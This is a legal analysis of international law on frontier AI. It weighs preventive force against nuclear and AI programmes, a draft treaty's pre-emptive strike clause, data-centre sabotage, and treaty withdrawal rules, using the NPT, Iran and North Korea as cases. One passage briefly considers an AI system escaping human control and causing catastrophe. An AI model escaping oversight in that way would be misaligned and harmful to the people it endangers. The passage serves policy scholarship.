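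Procedural duties can apply before any harm is shown. In 2015 the ICJ found that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road along a river on its border with Nicaragua without first assessing the environmental risk, even though Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. If the duty extends to AI, a state could breach it by letting a company start a dangerous training run without any assessment, whether or not harm followed.

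### Why the leaders would have to act first

On current evidence, a duty of care would require far more of the United States and China than of Marenia. American and Chinese developers train the most powerful models, and both governments have the experts and legal powers to supervise them. Each government would have to make developers assess dangerous training runs in advance, protect models from theft and be able to shut them down. It would also have to warn other countries of serious risks and consult them.

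For now Marenia would mainly need to know who was using its large data centres and for what. If one of its companies planned a run as dangerous as the largest American ones, Marenia would owe other countries the same care, even as a newcomer.

If no available precaution could make such runs acceptably safe, reasonable care would require stopping them. The leading developers would have to stop first, since they are closest to the danger. Precaution is therefore a poor legal argument for letting the leaders continue while everyone else abstains. To justify that exception, the licensed states would need evidence that their own runs were much safer than other countries' runs would be, and Marenia could ask to be judged by the same evidence.

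Marenia would struggle to enforce any of this, because neither the United States nor China generally accepts the ICJ's jurisdiction. It could instead follow Vanuatu's example and campaign for the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, to request an advisory opinion on the care states must take when they host frontier developers.

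## May states use force against a weapons or AI programme?

Necessity cannot excuse aggression, so a government that wants to bomb another country's data centres needs some other legal basis. Under the UN Charter, that basis can be Security Council authorisation or self-defence. Self-defence covers an armed attack and, many governments think, an attack that is about to happen. Most states and lawyers think it does not cover preventive force, which is used against a threat that may arise later. Israel and the United States have nevertheless bombed nuclear programmes, most recently in the war they began against Iran on 28 February 2026.

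### Attack, imminent attack and prevention

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence". Article 42 allows the Security Council to authorise military action. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Other states may help defend a victim that asks them to. D'Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, notes that a state acting in self-defence must report to the Council and has the burden of justifying its action. The force must also be necessary and proportionate.

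Governments have claimed self-defence in three situations:

- *An attack has begun.* If missiles are landing or troops are crossing the border, Article 51 plainly applies.
- *An attack is imminent.* The usual test comes from the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada, which British forces destroyed in 1837. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".
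- *An attack may come one day.* The other state is gaining the means to attack but has not decided to do so. Force at this stage is preventive.

Lawyers disagree about whether the *Caroline* test survived the Charter. *Israel's Airstrike Against Iraq's Osiraq Nuclear Reactor* (Ruys 2018) argues that the words "if an armed attack occurs" are too clear to allow it, but accepts that a state may intercept an attack already in motion. The United States accepts the use of force against an imminent attack, and the ICJ expressly left the point open in 1986. The dispute matters less for weapons programmes, because a programme is usually neither an attack in motion nor an imminent one.

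### Osirak and the Syrian reactor

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad, before it had received its fuel. The attack killed four people. Israel claimed self-defence under Article 51. It argued that Iraq had considered itself at war with Israel since 1948 and was building the reactor to make atomic bombs, and that bombing the reactor once it was running would have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad.

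The evidence was poor. France denied that the reactor had a military purpose, and IAEA inspectors had found no diversion of nuclear material. Ruys adds that Israel had quoted Saddam Hussein out of context and had acknowledged that Iraq could not have a bomb before 1985.

In *Resolution 487* (1981), the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter and found that Iraq was entitled to redress. It also recognised the right of all states to peaceful nuclear programmes.

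Governments gave different reasons for condemning Israel. China and Mexico insisted that self-defence requires an actual armed attack, while Britain saw no "instant or overwhelming necessity". According to Ruys, the United States mainly objected that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. But Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* quotes a broader American statement from 1981 that the capacity to destroy another state "cannot itself be considered a sufficient basis" for defensive force. Many governments also relied on Iraq's clean inspection record, so the case is a weaker guide to the legality of attacking a hidden reactor.

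Israel bombed a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in eastern Syria on 6 September 2007. It offered no legal justification and did not publicly admit the strike until 2018. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, but the IAEA concluded in 2011 that it very likely was one and that Syria should have declared it. The Security Council did not condemn the strike, and few governments protested. Their silence is weak evidence of a new right to use preventive force, because Israel had claimed no such right for them to accept or reject.

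### The attacks on Iran

On 13 June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile bases, commanders and scientists. Nine days later, the United States bombed three nuclear facilities. Danon and Sa'ar (2025), in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*, described an "existential and imminent threat" and a "last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons. They also pointed to the hundreds of missiles Iran had fired at Israel in 2024 and to an "ongoing armed conflict". They did not cite Article 51, but the United States cited it in the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (2025), claiming collective self-defence of Israel.

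The evidence against Iran was better than the evidence against Iraq had been. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards duties the day before Israel attacked. However, according to *United States Bombs Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Galbraith, 2025), American intelligence reports from early 2025 put Iran at least a year away from a missile warhead. They also concluded that Iran had not decided to build a weapon, although it could have produced weapons-usable uranium within days.

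Only Israel clearly supported the American strikes on Iran when the Security Council met. Besides Iran, six governments, including those of China, Pakistan and Sierra Leone, doubted or denied that the strikes were lawful. *Striking Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2025), a scholars' statement on Völkerrechtsblog, records that the 120-member Non-Aligned Movement condemned Israel's attack.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and their opening strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026), the United States invoked its own and Israel's self-defence, and called the war "the latest stage" of an existing conflict. The State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, gave a fuller explanation on 21 April, available as Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law*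 (2026). He wrote that the United States was not relying on a claim that an attack was imminent. D'Alessandra found that other officials had offered different reasons, including regime change and Iran's possible long-range missiles. The US director of national intelligence told Congress that Iran could begin developing intercontinental missiles before 2035 if it chose to.

In March the Security Council condemned Iran's retaliation against Gulf states and Jordan in a resolution with 136 co-sponsors, according to Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Qatar Sends Ninth Identical Letter to UN, UNSC Regarding Iranian Aggression* (2026). The Council did not mention the American and Israeli bombing. Verfassungsblog's *Condemning the Counterstrike Without the Cause* (2026) criticises this omission because the lawfulness of a counterstrike depends partly on the force that came before it. The omission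 does not amount to approval of the bombing, since the United States could have vetoed any criticism. Iran's right to defend itself against its attackers would not automatically let it strike other states. In early December talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, as ABC News reported in *Iran live updates* (2026).

### The majority view and three replies

Scholars were "nearly unanimous" that the Osirak strike was unlawful, according to the American law professor Anthony D'Amato, whom Ruys cites. Even William Taft, the State Department's legal adviser during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, accepted that a state may not strike another merely because the other might one day be able and willing to attack. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) defends the latest war but acknowledges that a "large segment" of academic lawyers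 disagrees.

In its 2002 National Security Strategy, the Bush administration claimed a right to act even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain. Just Security therefore slightly overstates the case when it says that the US government has never adopted the theory of preventive self-defence. But when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, it relied mainly on earlier Security Council resolutions.

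The most serious challenge to the majority view is the argument that a state may act in its last window of opportunity. Rubinstein wrote that a state cannot be required to wait until a hostile government has a nuclear missile ready to launch, because by then self-defence would be futile. He cited the British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem, who proposed in 2012 that deciding whether an attack is imminent should involve considering whether the defender will get another chance to act. Bethlehem was writing about attacks by armed groups, but the point also makes sense for missiles that arrive within minutes.

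The last chance to stop a weapon may come years before anyone decides to use it. If there is good evidence of a planned attack, a closing window of opportunity helps to show that force is necessary, but it is not itself evidence that an attack is planned. In 2025 American intelligence had not found that Iran had even decided to build a bomb. Israel described its window for the June strikes as the last, but another attack on Iran followed eight months later. Israel could answer that the June strikes had provided the extra time.

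A second argument relies on the scale of a possible attack. Kaplan defended the Osirak strike on the ground that a nuclear attack could have destroyed Israel, even though none was imminent. Scale is relevant to how much force is proportionate, and a government facing annihilation might reasonably act on less certain warning. But if scale alone justified force, Iran could claim the same right against Israel's nuclear sites, and Pakistan against India's. Sweden warned in 1981 that self-defence would then extend "almost limitlessly" to future dangers that each state defined for itself. Limiting the right to states that consider themselves responsible would create a two-tier regime that the other states never agreed to.

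Rubinstein relied most on the third argument, that the United States and Israel were already fighting Iran. He cited Iran's 2024 missile attacks on Israel and more than 100 attacks by Iran and its allies on Americans in Iraq and Syria between 2021 and 2024. In his view the June 2025 ceasefire was only a pause, so the United States did not have to justify its return to war separately. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* similarly defended Israel's June campaign as part of an ongoing conflict, and argued that it was proportionate because Israel stopped once it judged the immediate nuclear threat neutralised.

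A country under repeated attack does not need a new legal basis for every sortie. But the rules for determining whether an armed conflict exists serve mainly to protect soldiers and civilians, and the capture of a single soldier can be enough to trigger them. They do not establish who had the right to start or resume fighting. Xu (2025), in *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain*, cites the military lawyer Michael Schmitt, who thinks a state should reassess its right to use force when it attacks nuclear sites after a lull.

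On the facts, the argument was stronger for Israel in June 2025 than for the United States in February 2026. Iran had fired missiles at Israel, although that was eight months earlier and Israel had struck Iranian targets first. By 2026, President Trump had declared the June war officially over. Just Security points out that Rubinstein identified no Iranian attack on either country since then.

### Can building AI be an armed attack?

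The American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen conclude in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. The ICJ treats only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks, judging them by their scale and effects, and training a model uses no force against anyone.

Suppose Marenia, which has joined no AI treaty, starts a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP that would take more than a year and a half on its present chips. Other governments would have time to negotiate, impose sanctions or go to the Security Council, so they could hardly claim to have had no moment for deliberation.

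The position would change if Marenia had a finished system and planned to use it tomorrow to disable a neighbour's air defences before an invasion. The neighbour could then claim self-defence against an imminent attack, and the data centre running the system might be a lawful target. The neighbour's claim would rest on the planned attack and would be the same whether training the model had taken 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ FLOP.

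An AI system that might escape human control is a harder case. Supporters of early strikes can argue that a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe as soon as someone completed it, leaving no later moment for defence. But an accident that Marenia neither wants nor expects does not look like an armed attack by Marenia. In a 2003 case about attacks on shipping in the Gulf, the ICJ gave weight to whether Iran had aimed them at the United States. A court might treat Marenia differently if it knowingly launched a system it expected to kill people abroad. The attacking state would still need strong evidence about that particular system, and experts' general fears about AI would not be enough.

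### The "Protective Actions" clause

The draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website is meant to fill this gap. In *Article XII* the parties would recognise that superintelligence anywhere threatens them all, and that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions". Any party with "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence, or imminently intends to, could take Protective Actions, from cyber operations to military strikes, against both parties and non-parties.

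The *Caroline* test requires an attack to be about to happen. Article XII applies the word "imminently" to the project instead, so a state could use force when a training run was about to start. The clause does include real limits. Force would be a last resort, and the acting state would have to publish its reasons and could not seek territory or regime change. The treaty's Executive Council would review each action, but only afterwards, and the acting state would decide for itself whether its evidence was credible. These limits would restrain an attack, but they would not make it self-defence.

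Consent might provide a better basis for using force against parties. A government can lawfully invite foreign troops into its territory, so Marenia could ask another party to help it seize chips from a rogue company. It is much less clear that Marenia could agree today to be bombed in ten years even if it objects then. Supporters of such advance consent could cite the African Union's founding treaty, in which members accepted the Union's right to intervene against genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. But the members' assembly decides whether the Union intervenes, while under Article XII a single government could act alone.

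The safer view is that a state's consent must still exist when the force is used. Otherwise one government could sign away its successors' protection against attack, even though the ban on aggression is a peremptory norm, which a treaty cannot override. The 1960 guarantee over Cyprus raised the same doubt about whether a state can consent to force in advance.

Article XII poses a larger risk to the treaty than its drafters may realise. A treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void as a whole, like a coerced one, so if Article XII authorised aggression, the limits on training could be void too. A court would probably avoid that result by reading the clause to permit only force that the Charter already allows, but the clause would then add almost nothing to the parties' existing rights. It would be more prudent to leave military action out of the treaty and have the parties refer serious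 violations to the Security Council.

If Marenia has not joined the treaty, the parties cannot rely on consent to justify force, because they cannot enlarge their rights against an outsider by agreeing among themselves. Their duties under the Charter would also prevail over the treaty. If one of them bombed Marenia's data centres without Council authorisation or a valid claim of self-defence, the bombing could be an armed attack. Marenia could then defend itself and ask its allies for help.

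### When does sabotage break the law?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rival powers could deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The sabotage could range from covert interference to physical attacks on data centres, and the law treats these very differently.

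A missile strike on a data centre is a use of force. A cyber operation that causes comparable physical destruction or injury probably is too. Many lawyers consider Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges, a use of force, but Corn and Jensen note that no state has formally called it one. They think that corrupting data or disrupting a project would usually not qualify.

Interference short of force can still be unlawful intervention if it is coercive. Corn and Jensen conclude that whether an operation against an AI programme is coercive depends largely on its intended result. An operation meant to make Marenia abandon frontier AI would be hard to defend, because Marenia is free to develop it unless it has accepted a limit. Stealing information about the programme would be much less likely to count as coercion. Some governments, including France's, regard certain cyber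 operations as violations of sovereignty even without coercion, but Britain does not recognise a separate rule against them.

Marenia's position would be weaker if it had joined an equal cap and secretly broken it. The other parties could then take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may use to make a wrongdoer comply. These might include some interference with the forbidden project, but they cannot include force.

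Deterrence also depends on threats, and a threat of force is unlawful if the force itself would be unlawful. A nuclear power that threatens to retaliate against an invasion can at least claim that it would be defending itself. A power that threatens to bomb Marenia for training a model is threatening to strike first, and would need to show that an armed attack was imminent.

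## Can a state escape its lower rank by withdrawing?

A non-nuclear state can leave the NPT on three months' notice, which frees it from its treaty promise not to build nuclear weapons. In law, it then escapes the lower rank, but it does not join the upper one, which the treaty reserves for states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. It also remains bound by Security Council orders and any conditions it accepted when it bought nuclear equipment. Only North Korea has claimed to leave, and other governments still disagree about whether it succeeded.

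### The exit clause

Under Article X(1), in the text published by UNODA, a party may withdraw "if it decides" that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give all the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice, including a statement of the events it "regards" as having jeopardised those interests.

This wording lets a state decide to withdraw without anyone having to approve its reasons. Other governments can still object that the events are unrelated to nuclear weapons, as a fishing dispute would be, or that the state has breached its duty to act in good faith. In a 2008 case between Djibouti and France, the ICJ held that good faith limits a state's discretion even where a treaty lets the state judge its own essential interests.

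The NPT does not give any court jurisdiction to decide whether a state's reasons for withdrawing are good enough. The Security Council can decide whether a withdrawal threatens peace, but that is a separate question. In practice, each government decides for itself whether the departing state is still bound.

### When a treaty has no exit clause

If an AI treaty had no exit clause, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* would make leaving much harder. Article 54 allows a state to withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Under Article 56, a state cannot leave a treaty that has no withdrawal provision unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Even then, it must give at least twelve months' notice.

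North Korea is still a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty without an exit clause, although it tried to leave in August 1997. The UN Secretary-General replied that withdrawal did not appear possible unless all the other parties agreed.

Under Article 44, a state can withdraw only from the whole treaty unless the parties agree otherwise, so Marenia could not keep its access to the licensed states' models while dropping its promise not to train its own.

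Under Article 70, unless the treaty provides otherwise, withdrawal releases a state from performing the treaty but does not affect rights, obligations or legal situations that arose while the state was bound. If Marenia secretly trained a forbidden model in May and gave notice in June, it would still be responsible for the May breach.

### North Korea's one remaining day

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT twice, almost ten years apart:

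- *12 March 1993.* It gave notice, citing a joint American and South Korean military exercise and the IAEA's demand to inspect two suspected nuclear waste sites.
- *1 April 1993.* Britain, Russia and the United States, which keep the treaty's official records, questioned whether these were extraordinary events related to its subject matter.
- *11 June 1993.* After talks with the United States, North Korea "suspended" its withdrawal, one day before it would have taken effect.
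- *10 January 2003.* It announced that the withdrawal would take effect the next day, because only one day of the original notice remained. It cited hostile American policy and a new IAEA resolution.

North Korea argues that it gave proper notice of withdrawal in 1993 and never revoked it. The NPT does not mention suspending such notice, so no rule expressly required the three-month notice period to start again.

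The better view is that North Korea needed to give a new notice. The three-month notice period gives other governments time to negotiate or prepare, and a state that could suspend its notice on the last day could then leave overnight at any later time. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect, but does not provide for pausing one. North Korea's reasons had also changed by 2003, which suggests that it was making a new decision.

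But this objection may have delayed North Korea's exit by only three months. If the 2003 announcement counts as a new notice, North Korea left in April of that year, before its first nuclear test in October 2006. A government that argues North Korea was still bound when it tested has to show that the 2003 notice had no effect at all, for instance because the stated reasons did not qualify as grounds for withdrawal. Some governments, including the American one, still consider North Korea to be violating the treaty, according to Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a study of how an AI treaty might end.

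The other parties to the NPT have avoided deciding whether North Korea has left the treaty. At a preparatory meeting in 2003, the chair, László Molnár of Hungary, held North Korea's nameplate himself so that delegates did not have to decide whether to display or remove it. The Security Council was also unclear when it imposed sanctions in 2006. It demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal, which suggests that the withdrawal could still be undone. But it also demanded that North Korea "return" to the NPT, which suggests that it had left.

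The ambiguity over whether North Korea is still a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty has been convenient. If the other parties declared that it had left, they would concede that a state can break the treaty and then withdraw, but declaring that it was still a party would leave the treaty with a non-nuclear member that has nuclear weapons.

### Iran's withdrawal bills

Iran could become the second state to use Article X. In September 2026 Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran had not decided whether to leave and that its choice would depend on American behaviour, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026).

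On 20 September, the Egyptian news site Vetogate reported in *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026) that an Iranian member of parliament, Hossein-Ali Haji-Deligani, had submitted an urgent bill to withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He argued that after two rounds of attacks, membership brought Iran only harm. Another member, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, replied that senior officials had directed that Iran stay in the treaty. He thought Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, and warned that even debating withdrawal could be damaging.

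Ardestani's order of events would be the worst legally, because Iran would break Article II by building a weapon while still a party and would remain responsible for that breach after leaving.

On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the parliament's national security committee, said that members had registered several withdrawal bills and that parliament would act urgently once the country's leaders decided, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026). The same day, the foreign ministry said that Iran was still a party and had not decided to leave, according to Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026). By early December there was no report that Iran had given notice.

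Even if Iran passed a bill to leave the treaty, its government would still have to notify the other parties and the Council, then wait three months. If it gave notice on 1 January 2027, it would remain bound until 1 April.

Iran could give stronger reasons for withdrawing than North Korea did. Foreign attacks on safeguarded nuclear facilities are plainly related to the NPT's subject matter, and few governments would call them ordinary. The United States could reply that Iran's own breaches of its safeguards duties had led to the crisis. But Article X does not require the withdrawing state to be blameless, so this reply would be a better argument for holding Iran responsible for past breaches than for keeping it in the treaty.

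Leaving the NPT would also end Iran's main safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which lasts only as long as Iran is a party to the treaty. It would not release Iran from any Security Council order to suspend enrichment, but because of the "snapback" dispute, governments would disagree about whether such an order was in force.

### Making exit expensive

After North Korea's withdrawal, several governments looked for ways to discourage states from leaving without abolishing their right to leave. The Security Council endorsed three of them in resolution 1887 of September 2009. It encouraged suppliers to reserve a right to take back nuclear equipment and material if the buyer ended its safeguards agreement, and urged them to require that inspections of supplied items continue in that case. It also undertook to address any notice of withdrawal "without delay".

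Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, wanted the Council to go further and adopt a standing order in advance. A state that left after the IAEA had found it in breach would automatically have to keep its nuclear facilities under inspection.

These measures differ in whether they can bind a state that does not agree to anything new:

| Measure | Does it bind without new consent? |
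|---|---|
| Return of supplied equipment | Only if the buyer accepted a return clause in the supply agreement |
| Continued inspections | Only if the state accepted a separate duty that survives withdrawal |
| Automatic Council review | The Council can meet without consent, but a meeting creates no duty |
| A Chapter VII order | Yes, if no permanent member vetoes it |
| A stricter exit clause in the NPT | No, because an amendment binds only the states that ratify it |

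American law has long required return clauses in nuclear cooperation agreements. Such a clause survives withdrawal from the NPT because it belongs to a separate agreement, but suppliers cannot add one to an existing contract without the buyer's consent. It is also hard to enforce, because a reactor that has been running for twenty years is difficult to ship home and a government that has just left the treaty may refuse to hand it over.

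Amending Article X would be the least useful measure. All five nuclear-weapon states and every other party on the IAEA's board would have to approve the amendment, and a state planning to leave could decline to ratify it.

AI chips would be easier to take back than a reactor, and suppliers might be able to disable them without moving them. Finke describes proposals under which the parties to an AI treaty would hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and could stop development by withholding the keys. If Marenia accepted chips on those terms, it could lawfully leave the treaty but then find that most of its data centres no longer worked. Its existing chips came without such a condition, so Marenia would have to agree before anyone could add one.

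### How much notice should an AI treaty require?

Finke surveyed the exit and termination rules of eight treaties or treaty systems, covering nuclear arsenals, naval limits, biological weapons, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer. None sets conditions for ending the treaty because it has achieved its purpose. The rules deal mainly with states that want to leave early.

Notice periods for withdrawal vary. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months, like the NPT, and the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty required six. The Paris climate agreement requires a year, and no party could give notice in its first three years. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons also requires a year, and a state that is in an armed conflict when the year ends stays bound until the conflict is over. If the NPT had a similar clause, Iran could not have left over the war until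 the war ended.

Finke recommends that an AI treaty with a compute limit give parties a right to withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. In his example, China and the members of NATO have joined, and a country outside the treaty that was previously far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre was 12 months, and the fastest completed project had taken about four months. With four months' notice, a party could regain its freedom to train by the time its new rival was ready.

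Four months is a fairly short notice period, at the 28th percentile in a set of 86 international agreements that Finke cites.

Finke's notice period protects a party that needs to leave quickly, but the parties that stay need time to respond. Suppose Marenia has joined a licensed-developer treaty with a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP, has already bought enough chips, and starts building a gigawatt data centre on the day it gives notice. At the fastest pace, the centre would be finished just as its treaty obligations ended. It could power roughly 700,000 H100s, which could reach the threshold in about 17 days at the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume. If construction took 12 months, the other parties would have eight more months to respond.

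Under an equal cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, construction times would hardly matter, because Marenia's existing chips could reach the cap within a day. The notice period would therefore be almost the only warning. The drafters could lengthen the notice period to a year, keep inspectors in place until it ended, and treat building large new data centres during that year as a breach.

The notice period would also favour the leading states. The United States already has the chips and buildings, so it could start a huge run on the day its notice expired. Its departure would probably end the treaty in practice, as Japan's ended the naval limits of the 1930s. Marenia's departure might barely affect the others, so threatening to leave would give it much less leverage.

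### Consent against permanence

An easy exit strengthens the argument that a lower-tier state accepts its position. Governments that disliked the NPT's indefinite extension in 1995 could have left on three months' notice, and almost all of them stayed. If Marenia had the same choice under an AI treaty, the licensed states could cite its continued membership, as well as its original signature, as evidence of consent. But the restriction would then last only until Marenia decided that frontier AI was worth the consequences of leaving, which is when the other parties would most need Marenia to comply.

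A locked treaty gives those parties more security, and it is lawful. Under Article 56, a treaty that does not mention withdrawal is permanent by default, and a government can bind its successors. The weakness of a locked treaty is that after thirty years the licensed states could show only that an earlier government had agreed. Marenia might also refuse to join on such terms, or join and later cheat. Finke expects violations to become more likely when an agreement leaves states too little control over their own policy. For the other parties, a secret breach could be worse than an open withdrawal, which comes with notice.

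But he would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. In that case Marenia would have one less good reason to leave, but it might have others, for example if licensed states cut off the access they had promised to their models. Marenia might then be able to invoke Article 60 on material breach, but only after a dispute over how serious the breach was.

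A right to leave can also mean little when leaving would badly harm the state. If Marenia would lose nearly all its computing power by withdrawing, its decision to stay would be little better evidence of consent than a signature given under economic pressure.

Finke's main recommendation avoids part of the problem by limiting the treaty's length. The agreement would end after five years unless the parties agreed on conditions for relaxing the limits or extended it by two years. Marenia could accept a strict exit rule more easily for five years than forever. It should still check that the rule also burdens the licensed states. If Marenia had to surrender its chips on leaving while the United States could keep its data centres, the exit clause would add a second inequality to the first.

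## Does the law itself keep weaker states subordinate?

Every state has the same legal right to refuse a treaty, negotiate its terms or withdraw as the treaty allows, and the argument from consent relies on these rights. Scholars in the Third World Approaches to International Law movement doubt that these rights help former colonies much. They trace today's legal rules to colonial rule and argue that the rules still favour the states that made them. Their critique explains much about how unequal regimes arise, but it rarely shows that a regime is unlawful.

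### Sovereignty and the "civilised"

The movement dates from a 1997 conference at Harvard Law School. Its members build on the work of Mohammed Bedjaoui and other lawyers from the newly independent states of the 1960s and 1970s.

Antony Anghie (2006), in *The Evolution of International Law*, argues that jurists shaped the idea of sovereignty partly to decide which peoples did not have it. In the usual history, European states developed sovereignty among themselves after 1648 and colonies gained it at independence. Anghie starts with Francisco de Vitoria, a sixteenth-century Spanish theologian, who held that American Indians possessed reason, so natural law bound them as it bound Spaniards. This law formally gave both peoples the right to travel and live in each other's lands if they did no harm, but only the Spaniards were crossing the Atlantic. Vitoria considered expelling them an act of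 war, which entitled Spain to fight back and take territory.

By the nineteenth century, European lawyers taught that a state is bound only by rules it has accepted. But they used racial and cultural tests to deny that Asian and African societies were sovereign, so the rule did not protect them. John Westlake, a Cambridge professor, wrote in 1894 that the test of civilisation was whether a people's government could protect the way of life Europeans were used to at home. Yet colonial powers treated local chiefs as competent to sign away their land.

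In Anghie's account of decolonisation, the new states wanted to nationalise foreign companies on easier terms, and argued that the West had written the existing rules without them. Western governments replied that no new rule could bind the West without its consent, but that the old rules bound the new states as a condition of independence. The doctrine of custom also leaves out the new states' consent, because a colony was not yet a state and could not object while a rule was forming.

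Anghie describes a "dynamic of difference", in which jurists identify a gap between civilised and uncivilised peoples and devise rules to close it, but each attempt reveals new gaps. He finds this pattern in the League of Nations' mandates over "backward" territories. One British official wanted an Iraqi administration "which we can safely leave while pulling the strings ourselves". Anghie also sees the pattern in the American doctrine of pre-emptive force against "rogue states".

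The history is persuasive, but a rule's colonial origin does not show that the rule still subordinates anyone. The pattern Anghie describes is also hard to test, because he counts both a people's exclusion from the legal order and its inclusion as evidence. He does not conclude that poorer countries should abandon international law, since that would leave it to the powers he criticises.

### Institutions and pressure

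B. S. Chimni (2004), in *International Institutions Today*, argues that the WTO, the IMF, the World Bank, the UN and similar bodies are an emerging global state that serves powerful governments and a "transnational capitalist class", the owners of the largest companies and banks. He cites a committee that the heads of twelve multinationals formed in 1986 to lobby for worldwide rules on patents and copyright, which they obtained in the agreements that founded the WTO.

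Chimni argues that although no country has to join the WTO or borrow from the IMF, the world economy leaves poorer states little real choice, which he calls structural coercion. He adds that these states often have no effective part in drafting the agreements. Package deals also prevent them from rejecting one harmful agreement while accepting the rest, and stronger governments put pressure on delegations that resist. He accepts that powerful states give up sovereignty too, but thinks their loss is more apparent than real because they shape the rules.

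None of these four points invalidates a treaty under the Vienna Convention, but they give reasons to doubt that a signature shows a fair bargain. In *The validity of treaties concluded under coercion of the state*, Guilherme Del Negro (2017) argues that the drafting of Article 52 undermined consent and helped to entrench power politics. The article voids a treaty obtained by unlawful armed force, but strong states seldom need force to get a signature when they can use trade or aid.

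Del Negro sees some room to read Article 52 more widely, to cover economic and political pressure that amounts to true coercion. The 1969 declaration against such pressure gives this reading some support, but the same conference left the nineteen-state amendment out of the Convention. A court that adopted his reading would therefore give the amendment's supporters much of what they failed to win. His criticism of whom the rule protects is stronger than his argument that the rule already covers such pressure.

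Chimni concedes that institutions sometimes protect weak states from great powers acting alone, and he expected the benefits of institutions to prevail eventually over American unilateralism. But the United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body for years, which is hard to explain if the organisation serves American interests as well as he suggests. The blocking does support his view that rules constrain powerful states less, because few other members could have disabled the Appellate Body without losing trade.

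### Great powers and outlaws

Gerry Simpson, whose three senses of equality separate standing before the law from a say in making it, offers a different account of hierarchy, which he calls legalised hegemony. As he restates it in *Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux* (2013), legalised hegemony exists when minor powers recognise a small elite's superior status "as a political fact". That status gives the elite constitutional privileges and duties, and its members treat one another as rough equals. The Security Council fits this definition well. A licensed-developer treaty with wide membership would also fit, but supplier denial would not, because a country does not recognise anyone's special status merely by being unable to buy chips.

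Simpson's outlaw states are at the other end of the scale. Other governments deny them some of the ordinary protections of sovereignty because of their conduct or system of government. The sentence about Iran that helped cause the failure of the 2026 NPT conference would have moved Iran closer to outlaw status. Simpson also suggests that preventive self-defence, which he notes is not widely accepted, could be seen as an attempt to extend legalised hegemony.

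Simpson differs from Third World scholars such as Anghie about where hierarchy comes from and how much sovereign equality helps weak states. He begins with the great-power settlement at Vienna in 1815, while Anghie begins with colonial conquest. Simpson treats sovereign equality as one of three legal ideas, alongside great-power privilege and outlawry, that have together shaped the international order. Anghie argues in *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* (2005) that the colonial encounter shaped sovereignty itself and left the Third World's version "uniquely vulnerable and dependent". A weak state can use equality against privilege if Simpson is right, but equality will help it less than it might expect if Anghie is.

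### Whose weapons count as proliferation?

The NPT defines nuclear-weapon states only by whether they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so the same five states would qualify however recklessly they behaved. Governments often defend the nuclear order by distinguishing responsible owners from dangerous ones, but the treaty does not make this distinction.

According to Oxford Political Review's *Good Uranium, Bad Uranium* (2022), the political scientist Shampa Biswas argues that accounts of the Second World War portray the Allies as a force for good and leave out the suffering at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. She thinks this helps explain why people accept huge Western arsenals but regard any spread of nuclear weapons to other countries as dangerous. In *Nuclear Desire*, she also argues that well-meant efforts against proliferation draw attention away from the hierarchy they protect.

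The vocabulary is similarly unequal. A government usually calls its own missiles a deterrent and a rival's new ones proliferation, though both may carry the same kind of warhead. In the NPT, proliferation means the spread of nuclear weapons to new owners, so a nuclear-weapon state can double its arsenal without breaching Article I.

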